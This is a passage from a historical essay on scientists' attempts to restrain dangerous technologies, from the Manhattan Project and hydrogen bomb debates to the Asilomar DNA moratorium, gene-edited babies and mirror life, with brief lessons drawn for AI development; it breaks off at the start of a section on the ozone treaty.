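The way the Americans decided to go ahead better supports the elite view. Roosevelt received information only through Bush, and apparently approved the programme without consulting anyone else. Wellerstein finds it easy to imagine that a more bureaucratic process involving more people would have delayed or rejected the project. General Leslie Groves, who ran it for the Army, then bullied his way through military and civilian resistance. Such an arrangement lets a few capable people move very fast, but it also let Briggs hold up the whole American effort for months by leaving a report in his safe.

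A few people recognised the danger on America's behalf, and a very capable state acted on their warning. The Manhattan Project is good evidence that a country can build a technology most of its people do not understand, but it is not good evidence that those few people could have built the bomb in a weaker country.

They also got some things wrong. The German army reviewed its research in early 1942 and decided against a full bomb programme, judging that it would take too long and cost too much. The Americans began their all-out effort some months after their supposed rival had decided against one. Ord still considers the race reasonable, given what anyone outside Germany could have known. Albert Einstein, who had signed the letter that first drew Roosevelt's attention to the subject, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail.

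### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would later direct Los Alamos, led a small group of physicists studying possible bombs. Edward Teller, one of the group, realised that an explosion would produce unprecedented heat on Earth. He wondered whether it might start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the air's nitrogen or the sea's hydrogen. Such a reaction could have spread around the world.

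Oppenheimer took the possibility seriously enough to inform his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The physicists redid the calculations at once and concluded that the reaction could not sustain itself. It had seemed possible only because Teller had begun with very pessimistic assumptions.

Like an ordinary fire, a nuclear reaction in the atmosphere would spread only if each newly heated region released more energy than it lost. Very hot air radiates energy quickly, and because air is transparent, most of that energy escapes instead of heating the air nearby. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller made this argument in report LA-602. They chose the more dangerous value wherever they were unsure, and still found that the losses "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions", as quoted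 in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

The margin was smaller than that sentence suggests. In the worst case the three physicists considered, energy losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, though at temperatures far above anything the bombs of the time could produce. They thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but wrote that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and they recommended further work.

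LA-602 is dated 1946, but the first test explosion, Trinity, took place in July 1945, so those who went ahead with it relied on earlier calculations that nobody outside the project had reviewed. Ord observes that an ordinary academic paper gets more outside scrutiny. He adds that the physicists had a motive to find the bomb safe, since their country wanted it, and he questions whether one nation should have decided for the rest of humanity that the checking was thorough enough. Even under secrecy, the project could, as he suggests, have asked one team to argue as strongly as possible against proceeding and another to analyse the problem independently.

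Ord's strongest evidence that an independent check would have been worthwhile is a later test, Castle Bravo, in 1954. American weapons scientists predicted an explosion of five million tons of TNT and got one three times as large, because they had wrongly assumed that part of the fuel would contribute nothing. An error of that size would have eliminated a margin of 1.6. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because LA-602 deliberately exaggerated the danger and the Castle Bravo prediction did not. But the Castle Bravo scientists had spent longer on their calculation and knew more about the reactions.

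One correct calculation was enough to settle for everybody whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air. If it could, refraining from exploding one would have become a weakest-link task, in which one country's failure is everyone's, and the Americans would have had to convince their enemies as well as themselves. German leaders had heard of a similar danger. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, later wrote that Werner Heisenberg could not assure him that a chain reaction would stay under control. The American calculation was secret, so it could not have reassured or warned anyone in Berlin.

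### Work continues without a German rival

By late 1944 the project's officials had largely concluded that Germany posed no atomic threat. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left at the end of that year. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he explained that he had joined only to deter a German bomb and saw no reason to stay once he learned there would not be one. He is usually described as the only scientist to have left the project for reasons of conscience. At the time, he agreed to tell his colleagues he was leaving for a personal reason, so his departure could not serve as an example to them.

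The work did not slow down. The project spent about $454 million between January and August 1945, a quarter of its wartime total, according to monthly figures from the official history that a reader posted beneath Wellerstein's article. Its most expensive month that year was May, when Germany surrendered.

Rotblat thought that many of his colleagues stayed on the project because they were curious about the science, and that others hoped to save American lives in the war against Japan or feared for their careers. Many also knew less than their superiors. A group of Chicago scientists wrote in June 1945 that they had constantly feared German progress until the last day of the European war. Wellerstein argues that secrecy concealed the bomb's change from a weapon meant to deter Germany to one that officials assumed they would use against Japan.

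Ord describes an earlier case in which scientists felt pressure to race a rival who was not racing, because they did not know what the rival was doing. In 1943, some of the project's leading scientists feared that Germany might use radioactive material as a poison, and they began studying such a weapon themselves. They stopped when further analysis suggested that the Germans were unlikely to try it.

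### Attempts to influence the bomb's use

When the British findings reached Roosevelt in 1941, he restricted policy decisions to a small political committee, and Bush told the scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. Ord considers this a large mistake because the scientists had thought more about the bomb's consequences than the politicians had.

In 1944 Niels Bohr proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was used, hoping to avoid an arms race. Roosevelt seemed receptive, but Winston Churchill rejected the idea. Ord points out that the plan would have given away little, since Soviet spies were already supplying the secrets. He thinks no one can know whether it would have prevented the Cold War.

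By the spring of 1945 the main advisory body was the Interim Committee, which Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had set up. On 1 June it concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton brought the news to the project's Chicago laboratory. James Franck, a refugee physicist and Nobel laureate, led a committee there that included Leo Szilard and hurried to write a reply.

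In *The Franck Report* (1945), Franck, Hughes and colleagues described themselves as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" that the rest of mankind did not know about. They argued that neither secrecy nor control of uranium would protect the United States for more than a few years. Other nations might need three or four years to overcome its head start and eight to ten to draw level. A larger stock of bombs would not make the country safe either, because a weaker enemy might be tempted to strike first.

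They then argued that if an international agreement was possible, using the bomb on Japan without warning could destroy the trust the agreement would depend on. They proposed demonstrating the weapon in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations, the wartime alliance then founding the organisation of that name. If no agreement was possible, they expected an arms race and thought the United States should delay the start of that race to build a larger lead. Either way, they thought the case for using the first bombs immediately was weak.

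Their forecast was good, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. The argument for delay was weaker than they knew, because it assumed other countries would be relying on guesswork until the Americans revealed that a bomb was possible, but Soviet intelligence already had extensive information from inside the project.

The Interim Committee's scientific panel consisted of Compton, Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. On 16 June, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), the panel reported that scientists disagreed. Its members could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also advised telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it, and inviting suggestions for cooperation. They ended by saying that they had no special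 competence in political, social or military problems.

The Interim Committee sided with the panel on 21 June, according to Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. The politicians had experts on their side. Oppenheimer, Bush and the chemist James Conant, who helped to run wartime research, feared an arms race as much as Franck did, but they hoped that a horrifying first use would persuade the world to accept international control. Competent people agreed about the danger but drew opposite conclusions, and no calculation could decide between them. Wellerstein describes an uneven contest, in which scientists with access to power argued for what the authorities already found acceptable, and officials deliberately blocked scientists who did not.

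Szilard tried again on 17 July, the day after Trinity, when he and 69 others on the project signed a petition to Truman, who had become president after Roosevelt died in April. They asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the full terms of surrender and refused them, and to weigh the risk of starting an arms race. Truman never saw the petition. On 24 July he told Joseph Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, much less than the panel had recommended. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

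In 1939, when the government had no plan of its own for him to oppose, Szilard helped start a government project with a letter from Einstein. In 1945 he could not get a letter to the president, even with the support of dozens of the people doing the work. By then the government had spent nearly $2 billion and was at war, and it no longer needed its scientists' consent because they had finished the part that only they could do. The officials making the decisions had kept legislators uninformed but still worried about them. Szilard recalled James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, warning that Congress would want to know what it had got for the money.

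Soon after the war ended, Oppenheimer wrote to the government on behalf of the same scientific panel. In the letter, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces, he said that the nation's safety depended on making future wars impossible and could not rest wholly or even mainly on technical prowess.

### A four-year lead, despite the spies

The project kept its work secret from Congress more successfully than from Stalin. Soviet agents inside the British and American programmes, the most important of whom was the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on thousands of pages of documents. According to Ord, historians often estimate that this saved the Soviet Union one or two years in building its own bomb.

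| Country | First fission bomb | Years after the US | First fusion bomb | Years after the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | – | 1952 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | 1953 or 1955 | 1 or 3 |
| Britain | 1952 | 7 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1960 | 15 | 1968 | 16 |
| China | 1964 | 19 | 1967 | 15 |

The dates come from Ord, who gives two for the Soviet fusion bomb because the 1953 device got most of its power from fission.

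Ord draws a warning for AI from Soviet spying at Los Alamos. Some people have suggested building more powerful systems first and working on their safety just before they reach general intelligence. If ideas leaked as fast as they did from Los Alamos, rivals would get them two months to two years after each breakthrough, leaving the developer almost no lead in which to work on safety. He concludes that safety research has to proceed alongside the work on more powerful systems. He acknowledges that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, especially the many communist sympathisers in Western universities.

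Even with stolen knowledge, the Soviet Union had to find uranium and build its own plants before it could make a bomb. That delay protected the American lead more than secrecy did. Someone who stole an AI model's trained parameters would need hardware to run them but would not have to repeat the training, so a frontier lab could lose its lead much faster.

### The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb

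The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, sooner than most American officials expected. Teller, Lawrence and others wanted the United States to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, or "super", which would release energy by fusing light nuclei as well as splitting heavy ones. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the Army in 1947, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort.

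The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October. None of the eight members present favoured an effort to develop the hydrogen bomb. They thought a determined attempt had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. Once anyone had solved the problem of igniting it, they believed, only the difficulty of delivering it would limit its power. A weapon that could devastate hundreds of square miles could not be confined to military targets, and the committee was not sure it would be cheaper than fission bombs for the same area of damage.

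The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted it to commit unconditionally to never building the weapon. They wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that the danger to humanity wholly outweighed any military advantage. If the Soviet Union built one anyway, they argued, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply. They also saw holding back as a chance to limit "the totality of war" by example.

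Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel laureates in physics, wrote a separate opinion. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted American restraint to come with an invitation to other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors. The whole committee believed that nobody could be confident in a design without testing it, and Fermi and Rabi considered it highly probable that existing instruments would detect a test. A country that broke the pledge would therefore probably be caught before it had a reliable weapon. If it went on to produce or use one, the United States could retaliate with its atomic bombs.

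The difference matters for any attempt at restraint under pressure to race. The majority's commitment required the United States to accept whatever its rival did, while the pledge exposed it only to the disadvantage that built up between a rival's decision to cheat and the moment its test was detected. Szilard's 1939 plan had no comparable safeguard.

Neither group proposed disarmament. In the same report, the committee recommended studies of how to produce more nuclear material and a greater effort to develop atomic weapons for the battlefield. The Soviet government might have noticed those programmes more than the absence of a hydrogen bomb programme.

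### Truman's decision and whether restraint would have worked

The Atomic Energy Commission voted three to two against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted it, as did Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. Truman asked three officials to advise him: Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman. They recommended going ahead, although Lilienthal had serious reservations. On 31 January 1950 they met the president for about seven minutes. By the usual account, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when the three said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice. He announced the same day that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue.

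The United States exploded its first thermonuclear device on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union tested its partly thermonuclear bomb on 12 August 1953 and its first full hydrogen bomb on 22 November 1955. The majority of the committee had thought it by no means certain that the Russians would have a hydrogen bomb within a decade, but they had one in about six years.

Historians and participants have argued ever since about what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, maintained in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have followed that advice safely. It had many fission bombs, and in November 1952 it tested one with a yield of about half a million tons of TNT. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, thought the United States missed a chance by not exploring an agreement.

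Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, did not believe Stalin would have matched American restraint. In his memoirs he wrote that Soviet leaders would have taken it for a trick or a sign of weakness. The historian David Holloway came to a similar conclusion in *Stalin and the Bomb*. The timing supports them, because Sakharov and his colleagues had begun work on the weapon in 1948, well before Truman's decision.

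York and Sakharov could both be right. York was judging how far restraint would have set the United States back, while Sakharov was judging whether it would have stopped the Soviet Union. The Americans took 33 months to get from Truman's decision to their first test. As a rough estimate, if they had waited for the Soviet test of August 1953 and then taken equally long, they would have caught up in May 1956, about six months after the first full Soviet hydrogen bomb. If they had waited until November 1955, they would have been almost three years behind. Better computers might have shortened the gap, as might slower Soviet progress without an American test to match.

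The danger of a gap of six months or three years would have depended on how much the atomic stockpile deterred Stalin and his successors. The committee's members trusted it to be enough, and Truman's other advisers did not want to take that risk. Sakharov's view of how Stalin would have responded to a pledge is the best informed, but it is still a guess, because the United States never proposed one.

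## Recombinant DNA and later moratoria led by scientists

In 1974, eleven American biologists pledged to hold off on certain recombinant DNA experiments and asked scientists everywhere to do the same. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory working openly did.

Recombinant DNA is made by splicing together genetic material from different organisms. Research on it promised new medicines and a far better understanding of genes, but some of the researchers feared they might accidentally create a new disease. They knew of no such cases and had no good way to estimate the risk.

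### How the pause began

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was the first to hold back. In 1971 he was planning to put genes from a monkey virus into a common bacterium. His graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025), Berg dismissed the worry at first, then talked it over with colleagues and abandoned the experiment a few months later.

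Not everyone in this competitive field was so accommodating. That August Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, gave a talk at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Afterwards James Watson, its director and co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, complained that Lewis had not shared his viruses and listed ways to force him to. Lewis wanted recipients to acknowledge the possible hazards and agree to precautions first. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Lewis sent the samples a month later, and the NIH eventually adopted precautions of the kind he wanted.

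In June 1973 the biochemist Herbert Boyer told a Gordon Conference, an informal research meeting, about a much easier way to join DNA from different sources. Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. On the last morning the remaining participants discussed them for about half an hour and voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. In their letter, Singer and Soll (1973) asked for a committee to study the problem and recommend "specific actions or guidelines should that seem necessary". *Science* published the letter in September.

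The Academy put Berg in charge. He invited six colleagues to a one-day meeting in April 1974, and their recommendations appeared in *Science* on 26 July, signed by eleven scientists. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists worldwide to join the signatories in deferring two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. It also urged caution over a third type, asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. The signatories conceded that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile research would suffer.

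The request was bolder than Szilard's in 1939, which asked physicists only to stop publishing. It was also narrower, since most recombinant DNA research could continue. The planned meeting gave the pause a likely end, and some of the people asking for it were giving up experiments of their own.

Scientists' reactions to the moratorium varied. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop some of his own work and arguing for tighter restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, wished that the authors had made their case "less pompously". A word missing from the version in *Nature* had made it look as if they wanted to ban research he had been doing for years. But everyone kept to the moratorium, including those who disagreed with it, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for MIRI of what the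 episode might teach people worried about AI.

### The Asilomar meeting

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media. The NIH's National Cancer Institute and the National Science Foundation paid for the meeting. Berg settled the final list of invitations. The journalists agreed to publish nothing until the meeting was over.

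David Baltimore, another of the organisers, opened by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings and biological warfare, although he described recombinant DNA as "possibly the most potent technology" for biological warfare. A working group had drafted a passage calling for a treaty against altering microbes for any military purpose, but the organisers left it out of the statement they put to the meeting. Cobb quotes Baltimore explaining that some participants saw the matter as a philosophical question about the right of free inquiry.

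Even the remaining agenda was contentious. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, worried that the recommendations might turn into legislation. Watson, who had signed the July letter, called for an end to the moratorium, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months. On the third evening a panel of lawyers told the scientists that the public paid for their research and would insist on a say. One of them described the lawsuits that might follow an accident and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might write the rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves.

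The organisers spent the last night drafting a statement, and the participants voted on it shortly before lunch. Four or five voted against it, including Watson, Lederberg and Stanley Cohen, a Stanford geneticist who objected that he could not support wording he had not seen. The revised version, the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, recommended postponing a few experiments and resuming most of the work under safeguards matched to the estimated risk. The safeguards would be strictest at first, and scientists would adjust them as they learned more.

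One safeguard was to use organisms too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, championed the idea, and some participants stayed up late to design suitable strains. Those at the meeting agreed that anyone who produced such strains would make them freely available. This was a best-shot task, and it made the weakest-link task easier, because scientists with a safe strain had less reason to resent the restrictions.

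The day after the meeting closed, the NIH's new advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the scientists' provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

### Why it held

Universal compliance was a weakest-link task, because a single laboratory could break it. If 50 laboratories had decided independently, each with a 90% chance of complying, at least one would almost certainly have broken the moratorium, so something must have influenced all of them at once.

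Funders helped the moratorium hold. The NIH and a few similar bodies abroad paid for most of the research, and a laboratory that defied its colleagues would soon need some of them to approve its next grant. In Britain, the Medical Research Council set up its own working party in response to the Berg letter. Grace lists the funders' cooperation, the size of the field, and the prospect of legal liability and legislation among the factors that seem to have mattered.

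The desire for scientific credit probably also helped the 1974 moratorium hold, although the fear of being beaten to publication had helped defeat Szilard's plan in 1939. A biologist who did a forbidden experiment could get credit for it only by publishing or presenting it, which would have revealed the violation.

Delay also required little sacrifice. The pause lasted seven months and covered a small part of the field. No company yet had a product that depended on the deferred experiments, and no government publicly claimed to need them for its security. Physicists asked to hold back in 1939 had to consider Germany, whereas the biologists' main rivals were one another.

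### Cambridge and the people who were not invited

The NIH issued guidelines on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of containment, from an ordinary laboratory to one with airlocks and protective clothing. Institutions that ignored the guidelines risked losing their NIH funding. Canada and several western European countries agreed to follow them. Donald Fredrickson, then the NIH's director, preferred guidelines to laws because scientists would accept them more readily and the NIH could revise them more easily, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff saw a conflict of interest, since the same agency would both promote and police the research.

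On the day the guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on a laboratory that Harvard wanted to build for recombinant DNA research. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, openly opposed the plan. The council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend the riskier experiments, and it appointed a review board of residents who did not work in the field, including a nurse and a nun. After months of study, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules with some extra precautions. The council enacted the recommendations in February 1977 and set up a committee to inspect laboratories.

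Members of Congress also introduced at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1979, but none passed. Fredrickson estimated that he spent between a third and half of his working hours on the controversy from 1976 to 1978.

Some of this trouble came from letting scientists choose the questions. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, wrote to the Asilomar meeting that molecular biologists were not "capable of wisely regulating this development alone". The participants never formally discussed the letter, and Brenner later said that most of them read it and threw it away. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist in the group's genetics branch, but he wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control the direction of research. They did not invite him, according to Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025). Another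 member of the group thought that one left-wing guest among 150 would have been a set-up anyway.

Many outsiders cared most about the subject Baltimore had ruled out. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debates in Germany and the United States, quotes a 1975 *New York Times* report that linked recombinant DNA with altering human beings and creating "armies of obedient slaves". The meeting dealt only with laboratory accidents, so it could not answer such fears.

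The narrow agenda had an advantage, because in four days the participants barely managed to agree on containment, and they would almost certainly not have agreed on eugenics. But leaving the public out only postponed the argument. When Cambridge's residents got a say, they studied the evidence and reached conclusions close to the experts'. In 1978 the government insisted on adding lay members to the NIH's advisory committee. Fredrickson accepted them reluctantly, fearing that they would not follow the science, but later came to support the change because it eased the political tension. Both episodes count against the assumption that a competent minority has to bypass everyone else.

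### The insulin race

There was some money at stake in 1974. On 24 June, a month before the Berg letter appeared, Cohen formally disclosed to Stanford the gene-splicing method he and Boyer had developed. Both men signed the letter. Stanford filed for a patent in November, while the moratorium was in force. Two former collaborators refused to sign away their claims as co-inventors, and Berg feared that publicity about the patent would derail the discussion of safety. Few participants at Asilomar knew about the patent application.

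Stanford argued that a patent could make the technique safer, because the university could require companies that licensed it to follow the NIH guidelines. Niels Reimers, who ran the university's licensing office, admitted that the main safeguard was still the responsible conduct of scientists.

Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976, and within a year several groups were racing to make insulin in bacteria. Early in 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of genetic material that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. Yi's account suggests that this was an honest mistake at first, but the laboratory discovered the breach on 4 February and kept working with the results for weeks before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the same university reported that among young scientists in the race "it seemed almost chic not to know the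 NIH rules".

Genentech responded differently to the rules, which were strict about genes taken from animals and people because such material might carry something harmful. The rules did not cover artificial genes, so the company had chemists build an insulin gene from scratch. Its scientists and their partners produced insulin this way in 1978, and Genentech is generally considered to have won the race.

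Commercial pressure therefore led one group to neglect the rules and another to find a way around them that was probably safer. The existence of a fast, compliant method made the difference. If the only way to make insulin had been forbidden, the norm would have come under much more pressure than it did in 1974.

The NIH could not enforce its guidelines on private companies by withdrawing grants, because they had none. The National Library of Medicine says that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies used their powers to make the few private laboratories comply. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, say that companies complied voluntarily. These accounts can both be true if companies chose to follow the guidelines before anyone forced them to. They had reason to, since they needed regulators to approve their drugs and a stricter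 law from Congress would have cost them more.

A biologist who complied with the moratorium in 1974 faced a few months' delay and perhaps some lost credit. By 1977, complying with restrictions could mean losing a patent and a market. A frontier AI lab that pauses faces a similar commercial risk, since the models it would delay are its products.

### The Soviet weapons programme

At the end of the Asilomar meeting, a Soviet delegate said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. By then his government had started a secret programme, FERMENT, to use recombinant DNA in biological weapons, though he may not have known about it. Cobb takes the account of FERMENT from the standard history of the Soviet effort and notes that the work had some success.

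The Soviet Union had also signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. It took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar, and in 1980 its members confirmed that it applied to recombinant DNA. But the treaty has no provisions for verification, as Imperiale and Casadevall point out. The Soviet programme grew through the 1980s, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it only in 1992.

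None of the pressures that worked on university biologists applied to the Soviet weapons programme. It had its own money, its scientists did not need to publish the secret part of their work, and the state rewarded them for results that their foreign colleagues would have condemned. Soviet scientists also understood what the technology could do. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist and a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had the access to power that Szilard lacked in 1945, and he used it to help persuade the leadership to start a programme applying the new genetics to weapons.

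American restraint did not reassure the Soviet side either. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly influenced by Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who later emigrated to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe the Americans had stopped. Sakharov expected a similar reaction to an American pledge on the hydrogen bomb.

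Meselson was not at Asilomar, and Cobb suggests that he would have brought a better understanding of the weapons problem. He probably could not have changed the outcome, because a government willing to break a treaty was unlikely to obey a statement by 150 biologists. But if he had raised the subject, the participants might have said more clearly that their agreement covered only accidents in open laboratories.

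It is uncertain how much the omission mattered. Imperiale and Casadevall say there has been no documented biological attack by one state on another since the treaty took effect. Grace reports Baltimore as saying that natural organisms remain more promising as weapons than artificial ones. The scientists' norm gave no protection against a state that wanted to misuse the technology, so the world may have been lucky in how the technology turned out.

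### A danger that did not appear

The accidents that biologists feared did not happen. The NIH began to relax its rules at the end of 1978, and revised guidelines took effect in January 1979. Experiments with the standard laboratory bacterium had caused no harm, and new findings about genes made some of the original worries look less plausible. According to the National Library of Medicine, three decades of research did not accidentally produce any new epidemic pathogens. Imperiale and Casadevall call the fears expressed at Asilomar "greatly overstated".

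The episode showed that biologists could stop, agree on rules and loosen them as evidence came in, but not that the rules would have contained a real danger, because there seems to have been little danger to contain. A laboratory that cheated in 1974 would probably have hurt nobody, and when a San Francisco laboratory did break the rules, no harm followed.

Some of the precautions were useful regardless. Scientists had been entering the field without training in how to handle germs, and the Asilomar recommendations included basic measures such as not eating in the laboratory and not sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth. Grace reports that Berg considered better laboratory safety one of the meeting's most important results.

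Nobody could have known in July 1974 that the danger would turn out to be small, and the pause was meant partly to find out, so it would be unfair to call it a mistake in hindsight. It was also easy to reverse. Critics such as Watson still thought it was not worth the delay, and they would have had a stronger case if the strict rules had lasted for decades instead of about three years.

### Gene-edited babies

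Forty years later, biologists tried the method again. CRISPR, a cheap and precise tool for editing genes, had made it conceivable to make heritable changes to human embryos. In early 2015 a group published a call to discourage clinical attempts to do this. The group included Berg and Baltimore, which clearly invited comparison with Asilomar. *Trust in Science*, a paper on the proposed ban, describes the same sequence as in the 1970s, with informal talks among colleagues leading to a published letter and then to a larger conference. The journalist Victor McElheny had reported on gene splicing for the *New York Times* in 1974. In *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*, McElheny (2015) took a different lesson from the earlier controversy and warned against letting irrationality derail the new debate.

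The American, British and Chinese academies hosted the conference in Washington that December. Baltimore chaired it, and its whole agenda was a subject he had kept out of the 1975 meeting. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to edit embryos for a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate. They allowed laboratory research to continue.

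In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. The news broke just before the academies' second summit, in Hong Kong, where he defended his work and the organisers condemned it. Several American scientists had known about his plans, and some had tried to dissuade him, but none had warned the public. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

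The 2015 statement lacked most of what had sustained the 1974 moratorium. CRISPR was cheap, thousands of laboratories could use it, and fertility clinics had the other necessary skills. No common funder existed to enforce the norm. Chinese investigators found that He Jiankui had raised his own money and deliberately avoided supervision. The statement also gave no date or test for deciding when society had agreed, so an impatient scientist could tell himself that the conditions were nearly met.

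A biologist in 1974 would also have gained little scientific credit from a forbidden experiment that others would soon do legally. He Jiankui, by contrast, expected to become famous for producing the first gene-edited babies, and he kept his work secret until it was too late to stop. His colleagues' condemnation and his prison sentence may have deterred imitators, since no one else has announced the birth of a gene-edited child. But a norm enforced by punishing people afterwards does not protect the first children born in violation of it.

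Investors may now be weakening the norm without breaking it. In 2025 a San Francisco company called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. The 2015 statement permits such research, but the funding gives investors a financial interest in when embryo editing goes ahead.

### The warning about mirror life

The most recent attempt began at a much earlier stage of the technology. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in a mirror-image form, as a left hand mirrors a right. Mirror life would be an organism built from these mirror-image molecules. None exists yet, and Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to make one in 10 to 30 years.

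In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could pose an unprecedented danger to people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody try to create such bacteria, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, unless strong evidence emerged that the fear was mistaken. Some of the 38 had hoped to build mirror cells. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had worked towards one with money from the National Science Foundation, but gave up that aim.

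There has been less open opposition than in 1974. John Glass, a synthetic biologist and co-author of the paper, has said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. Scientists discussed it in February 2025 at a conference marking Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, and again in Paris and Manchester later that year. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. The effort is broader than Berg's, which began with a meeting of seven people.

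Agreement on the principle has not yet settled the rules. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might expect. Mirror-image molecules could be useful as medicines, and making them is ordinary chemistry, but it is hard to decide where research should stop between useful molecules and a living cell. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, describes a debate between scientists who want to ban the research outright and others who would accept heavy restrictions. In November 2026, Glickstein was still writing for officials who might be new to the subject.

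Starting early helps because nobody yet sells a product that requires a mirror organism, so little is lost by refusing to build one. The few laboratories that might try depend largely on public and charitable money, so funders could do for mirror life what the NIH did for recombinant DNA. Their influence will shrink if the component technologies become profitable, because companies could then pay for further steps themselves and would stand to lose money if the limit were set in the wrong place. The race to make insulin began less than two years after Asilomar, whereas there may be a decade or more to agree on a limit for mirror life. A secret state programme could still ignore that limit as easily as the Soviet Union ignored the rules on recombinant DNA.

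## The ozone treaty: from a few experts and firms to almost every country

Mirror life has no industry to defend it yet, but chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), one of the cases Muehlhauser suggested studying, already had a large one before anybody suspected they were dangerous. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosol sprays, insulating foam and electronics because they were cheap, nonflammable and nontoxic. In 1987 a group of governments agreed to cut CFC production under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that every country eventually joined.

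### The finding of 1974

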